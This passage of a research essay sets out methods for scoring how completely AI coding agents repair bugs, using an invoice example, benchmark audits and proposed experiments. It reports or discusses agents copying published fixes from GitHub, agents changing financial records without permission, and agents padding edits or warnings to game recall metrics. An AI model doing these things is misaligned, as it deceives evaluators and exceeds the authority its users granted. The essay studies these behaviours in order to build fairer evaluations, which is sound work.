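The researchers judged the formulas mainly by whether they led to the right decision about inspecting again, since an estimate can be somewhat wrong and still lead to the right decision. In this example, the reviewers have found about 10 of 12 items, or 83 percent, so designers who wanted at least 90 percent would ask for another search.

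The estimate can be far too low if the reviewers think alike. If both look only at code, and one lists 8 items while the other lists 6 of the same 8, the formula gives (8 × 6) / 6 = 8. The list looks complete, although both reviewers missed the database. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that, with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low.

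Two reviewers with different specialties cause the opposite problem. If one looks mostly at code and the other mostly at data, they might have only one item in common, and the estimate jumps to 48.

Mistaken items also inflate the estimate. If 2 of the first reviewer's 8 items turn out not to be required, and the second reviewer didn't list them, the estimate should be (6 × 6) / 4 = 9, not 12. Takamatsu and colleagues show that when one list is complete and correct, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 divided by the share of correct items in the other list. Only 81.8 percent of the simple text search's matches were real, so its estimate was 1 / 0.818, or about 1.22, times the true number. Designers should check every item before they use the formula.

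Nobody seems to have used capture and recapture on the consequences of a repair. It is probably most useful as a warning that a list is too short, and a high estimate is a good reason to keep looking. The search may still be unfinished when the estimate is low.

### Step 2: Check each item

Some consequences are easy to test automatically and others need a person's judgment. The weights in this table, which show how much each item matters, are invented for the example.

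| Item | Check | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| C1: invoice total | Hidden test on several invoices | 2 |
| C2: refund routine | Hidden test that refunds a new invoice | 3 |
| C3: nightly export | Comparison of the accounts before and after the repair | 2 |
| C4: old totals | Inspection of the database and of the agent's final message | 2 |
| C5: documentation | A person reads the revised rule | 1 |

Like PatchDiff, the check for C3 compares behavior, but it compares the repaired program with the original, whose accounts were correct. SpecBench's tests of combined features would also suit C2 and C3.

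The checks used to score a repair also need testing. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026), a study of repairs to software that connects AI models to tools, found patches that corrected one output but omitted another, or that updated only some of the files containing a setting. It recommends checking for plausible incomplete repairs like these and for damage to existing behavior, while still accepting solutions that differ from the developers' own. It also says every check should be traceable to the issue and the evidence from the fix.

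For the invoice, designers could write five repairs that each leave out a different item. The check for the missing item should fail and the other four should pass, except where one item depends on another. Designers should also write at least two different complete repairs, both of which should pass every check. One could correct the truncation inside the refund routine, and another could make that routine call the invoice function.

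Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, tried a similar method on the instructions given to customer-service agents and other assistants. One model wrote deliberately faulty versions of the instructions, such as one that let the agent skip an identity check. The tests caught 86 to 100 percent of the faulty versions that changed the agent's behavior. Rehan also hid 30 to 60 percent of the tests from the model writing the instructions. When the requirements changed, successful runs passed every or nearly every visible test but only 78 percent of the hidden ones on average. These were small, fully specified tasks, so a real codebase would be harder.

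### Step 3: Calculate the scores

The method reports four results separately.

- **Consequence recall** is the total weight of the items handled, divided by the total weight of all the items. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of item *i*, and *h*ᵢ is 1 if the repair handled it and 0 if not, recall is Σ*w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ.
- **Edit precision** is the number of edits that the problem required, divided by the number of edits made.
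- **Regressions** are counted one by one.
- **The all-or-nothing score** is 1 if the repair handled every item and caused no regressions, and 0 otherwise.

The weights in the invoice example add up to 10.

| Repair | Visible test | Consequence recall | Edit precision | Regressions | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Fails | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| C1 only | Passes | 0.2 | 1/1 | 1 | 0 |
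| C1, C2 and C5 | Passes | 0.6 | 3/3 | 1 | 0 |
| C1 to C3, with one needless edit | Passes | 0.7 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| C1 to C3 and C5, with a clear warning about C4 | Passes | 1.0 | 4/4 | 0 | 1 |

The last four repairs get the same result on the visible test, but their recall ranges from 0.2 to 1.0. The one-line patch has perfect edit precision because its only edit was necessary, so it would look excellent if scored on precision alone.

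C3, the export, should count as handled only if the agent has also corrected the invoice function. The accounts were correct before anyone touched the program, so without this rule an agent that did nothing would score 0.2, the same as the one-line patch. If the agent corrects the function but doesn't adjust the export, the omission lowers recall and also appears as a regression, so anyone who combines the results into one number should avoid penalizing the agent twice.

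Designers should fix the weights in advance and publish the unweighted score too. Without weights, the repair of C1 to C3 scores 3/5, or 0.6, so the weights don't make much difference here. If a small change in the weights reverses the ranking of two agents, we shouldn't trust the ranking.

The all-or-nothing score matters because an agent with high average recall can still leave many repairs incomplete. An agent that handles each of the five items in a repair 90 percent of the time has an average recall of about 0.9. If its misses are independent, it completes only 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of the repairs.

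Other researchers have measured parts of this. *Active-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents fix bugs that nobody has reported, calculates recall and precision by matching an agent's edits to the reference patch, and reports separately whether the tests pass. Nashid and colleagues' count of edited files measured only recall, because it did not penalize extra edits.

But matching edits to one reference patch is risky. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) found in *From Finding to Fixing* that successful repairs often edit code that the reference patch doesn't touch. Goel and colleagues' method of undoing one block at a time is a better test of whether an edit was needed. If there is a check for every item, this method should mistake fewer useful edits for needless ones.

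### Credit for a warning

C4 is the item that careless scoring is most likely to get wrong. Suppose the agent has no permission to change financial records. It can change them anyway, say nothing, or tell someone. If only corrected totals earn credit, the evaluation rewards the agent for exceeding its authority and, like BOBA-Bench, gives a useful warning no more credit than silence.

A warning should earn full credit if someone could act on it. For the invoice, it would have to identify the affected totals and make clear that the agent hasn't corrected them. The agent could, for example, write that totals stored before the repair may be a cent low, and attach a query that lists them. A warning like "You may want to review your data" should earn little or nothing, because it applies to almost any repair.

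The scoring rule should depend on what the agent was allowed to do. An agent with permission to correct the totals shouldn't get full credit for leaving the work to someone else, unless it had a good reason to ask first. An agent without permission should get no credit for changing them, and graders should record the change as a separate violation.

To prevent cheating, graders often copy only the agent's code changes into a clean version of the program and test them there. This would discard any corrections the agent made to the database and any warning in its final message, so graders need to save those as well.

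### An experiment that isolates visibility

The scores show how much an agent misses but not why. To find out whether visibility matters, researchers could reveal a consequence to the agent in some runs and hide it in others. Every run would use the same program, complaint about invoice 1042 and time limit. The agent would also see a test that refunds the invoice in the first group of runs, and an unrelated test of similar length in the second, so that extra material alone couldn't explain the result.

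The same hidden test would then check refunds in both groups. If agents repaired the refund routine in 60 percent of the runs where they could see the refund test and 30 percent of the runs where they couldn't, the visibility gap would be 30 percentage points. Researchers should vary which consequence they reveal, so they can also see whether an agent that learns about refunds becomes more likely to check the export.

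SWE-sweep contains the nearest existing experiment. Its agents normally receive a project with many bugs and no information about any of them. On 20 of the projects, with 684 bugs, Lieret and colleagues revealed more:

| What the agent was told about each bug | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Which files to change | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Which lines to change | 19.2% | 10.7% |
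| The original bug report | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| The report and the lines | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| The report and the lines, with a separate run for each bug | 87.3% | 82.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could repair most of these bugs once it was told about them, so only a small part of its low score comes from being unable to write the fix. Describing the fault helped far more than giving its location. Luna's result nearly doubled when it could deal with each bug separately, so the amount of work also mattered for Luna.

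But these bugs were mostly unrelated to one another, so the experiment shows how well agents find faults that nobody has mentioned, not whether they follow up the consequences of a fault they have just repaired. Following up should be easier, since the first repair gives them something to search for.

In the SWE-Gym audit, Zhang and colleagues added requirements that the issues had left out. The model then solved those tasks in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven. The comparison with the refund example is limited, because the agent could have found the refund routine but often had no way to discover the requirements missing from these issues.

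Researchers also have to decide how much to tell the agent. When Shi and colleagues added tools' predictions of the fault's location to an ordinary bug report, agents solved slightly fewer bugs in 17 of 18 comparisons. Telling agents the cause of the bug helped more than telling them only the correct location. So a refund test that shows the wrong amount is probably a better way to reveal C2 than a file name.

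### Separating training from inability

A visibility gap doesn't show that training caused the problem, because even an agent with no bad habits would do better when someone pointed out the refund routine. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to measure the gap in the same model before and after reinforcement learning. They would also have to train at least two versions, one rewarded for passing narrow tests that check only the reported symptom, and another rewarded for passing broad tests that also check the consequences.

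The invented numbers below illustrate what different explanations predict. Each cell gives the percentage of runs in which the agent repairs the refund routine, first with the consequence hidden and then with it revealed.

| Explanation | Before reinforcement learning | After training with narrow tests | After training with broad tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests teach neglect | 30, 60 | 20, 85 | 70, 88 |
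| Narrow tests leave an old habit in place | 30, 60 | 42, 85 | 70, 88 |
| Poor search that neither kind of training changes | 30, 60 | 42, 85 | 43, 86 |
| Inability to make the repair | 5, 10 | 7, 12 | 8, 13 |

In the first row, training with narrow tests makes the agent much better at repairing refunds when it sees the problem, but less likely to repair them when nobody mentions refunds. Inability can't explain that drop, because the agent became more able. In the last row, the agent fails even when it knows exactly what is wrong.

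The middle rows show why the gap alone can mislead. In the second row, the gap grows from 30 to 43 points after training with narrow tests, even though the agent improved by about the same proportion in both situations. Before training, its success rate with the consequence hidden was 50 percent of its rate with the consequence revealed, and afterwards it was 49 percent. In the first row, this ratio falls to 24 percent, which does indicate growing neglect. The narrow tests in the second row left the agent's existing habit in place, whereas broad tests would have corrected it.

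Real results would probably mix these patterns. Researchers could also leave one kind of consequence, such as documentation, out of the broad tests and see whether agents trained with those tests still handle it more often. That would help show whether they had learned a general habit or only what tests usually check.

By a standard calculation, the experiment would need about 290 independent runs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 30 to 20 percent. Repeated attempts at one program aren't independent, so the runs should cover many programs. Researchers should also train each version more than once. Outside researchers could run this experiment with small models like those in the *Arctic-SWE* and SWE-Gym studies, but only the developers of the leading models can test those models' checkpoints.

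### Tests that require something nobody stated

A hidden test is unfair if a careful agent couldn't have known what it would check. OpenAI found many such tests in its audits of two major benchmarks. In February 2026, it reported on 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4 percent of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test for the code-checking tool Pylint imported a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the issue, so many valid solutions failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked behavior that wasn't in the task description.

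These percentages apply only to the tasks that o3 found difficult, which were the only ones OpenAI audited in this study. They amount to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that advice in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict and others too weak. Human reviewers judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4 percent of the tasks, while the review led by AI agents did so in 4.1 percent, so the agents may have been less likely to notice missing checks.

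In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) presented a corrected version of the benchmark. The researchers repaired or removed 480 of the tasks, including 141 whose tests required something that the instructions didn't state. For most of those 141, they added the missing requirement to the instructions. For each instruction they corrected after the audits, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or solution wrote a new solution from the corrected text alone. The researchers accepted the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

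They also discarded 33 tasks with weak tests because they had decided not to write new tests. In one task, the tests for a data cache checked only how it handled errors, so functions that stored and retrieved nothing could pass.

The corrected benchmark is much fairer, and Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 percent of it. But the instructions now state every behavior the tests are supposed to check. A high score therefore shows that an agent can follow instructions, but not that it can find what they leave out. Finding C2 is the task in a completeness evaluation, so the bug report can't mention it.

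Designers could use SWE-sweep's rule that the project must contain evidence for every item on the list, even those the report doesn't mention. Engineers could attempt each repair with only the report and the code, then review the full list. If none of them found an item and most still thought it unreasonable to expect after seeing it, the designers should remove it.

When no agent ever handles an item, its test is also worth checking, since the consequence may seem difficult only because the test is bad. In the SWE-Gym audit, 74 percent of the tasks that the model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20 percent of the tasks it solved sometimes.

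### Whose judgment decides what matters

Maintainers and agents notice different things, so the list depends on who writes it. In PROBE, Paina and colleagues had ten models search code from the start of 2025 and compared the models' findings with the bugs maintainers fixed over the next 18 months.

The best run found 20.8 percent of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. At most 8.1 percent of any model's findings matched one of those bugs, but a panel of models judged 84 percent of a sample of the unmatched findings to be real. Agents mostly reported faults visible in a few lines of code. Wrong calculations and comparisons made up 19 percent of their findings but 10 percent of the maintainers' fixes. The bugs that maintainers had fixed were more likely to appear only in a particular environment or when a person looked at the output.

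If models alone wrote the list of required consequences, the list might favor the kinds of consequence that models already notice. Using two runs of one model as the two reviewers would be even worse. Within a typical category of bug, runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Because capture-recapture estimates fewer missing items when reviewers overlap more, it would make a very incomplete list look nearly finished.

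A list based only on the maintainers' work has the opposite problem, because it would count many valid edits as needless. Paina and colleagues estimate that an agent that found exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years would score only 26 to 47 percent precision against the first 18 months of fixes. Graders should therefore examine edits that match nothing on the list, and could classify each as required by the fault, useful but unrelated, or needless. Of these, only the required edits should count toward the numerator of edit precision. Graders should report the useful but unrelated edits separately, since a user may not want them even if they are correct.

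PROBE also has mixed evidence on model judges. The panel had to demonstrate each bug with real input, and a human grader agreed with 93 percent of its verdicts, leaving out findings that either had marked inconclusive. But when a model reviewed the reference bugs, it agreed with a person barely more often than expected by chance. Of 100 bugs, the person rejected 12 and the model rejected 17, with only 6 in common. The panel may have done better because it had to run something. Judges of C4 and C5 should likewise have to point to the database rows or the sentence that supports their verdict. People should also check a sample without knowing which agent did the work.

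### Leaked solutions

An agent that remembers or finds the developers' fix can score well without looking for consequences. OpenAI reports that every leading model it tested could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the task description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. In one session, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a setting that the hidden tests required but the issue didn't clearly ask for. That information came from the release notes of a later version of Django.

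Agents can also look up the answer. During work on SWE-Bench Pro V2, one model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of them. The researchers now let agents contact only the model itself, and they remove the later project history from the files.

Leaks would especially distort the visibility experiment. If the agent already knew the developers' complete change, it would repair the refund routine whether or not anyone revealed it, and the gap between the two conditions would look small. Newly planted faults are safer because nobody has published a fix for them.

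### Agents that pad their work

If developers reward consequence recall, agents may learn to change or mention everything that could matter. In PROBE, the models that found more of the maintainers' bugs were mostly those that reported more bugs in total (correlation 0.94), while their precision hardly changed. Ranking models by recall alone would therefore largely reward them for reporting more bugs.

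Edit precision discourages needless code changes, but agents could also pad their warnings. An agent that listed 40 possible problems might include the old invoice totals, but the user would probably never read that far. Graders should measure the precision of warnings too, and give no credit for a correct warning that the user is unlikely to find.

In training, the reward could be consequence recall minus, say, 0.05 for each needless edit or false warning. The repair of C1 to C3 with one needless edit would earn 0.65, and a complete repair with no needless edits or false warnings would still earn 1. This wouldn't penalize the agent for necessary work, as a penalty for patch size would.

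The evaluation should also include faults that have no further consequences, where the one-line patch is the complete repair. FixedBench used a similar control when it gave agents programs that needed no repair. If an agent changes the refund routine when the routine truncates, but not when it already rounds correctly, the agent must have checked what the routine does.
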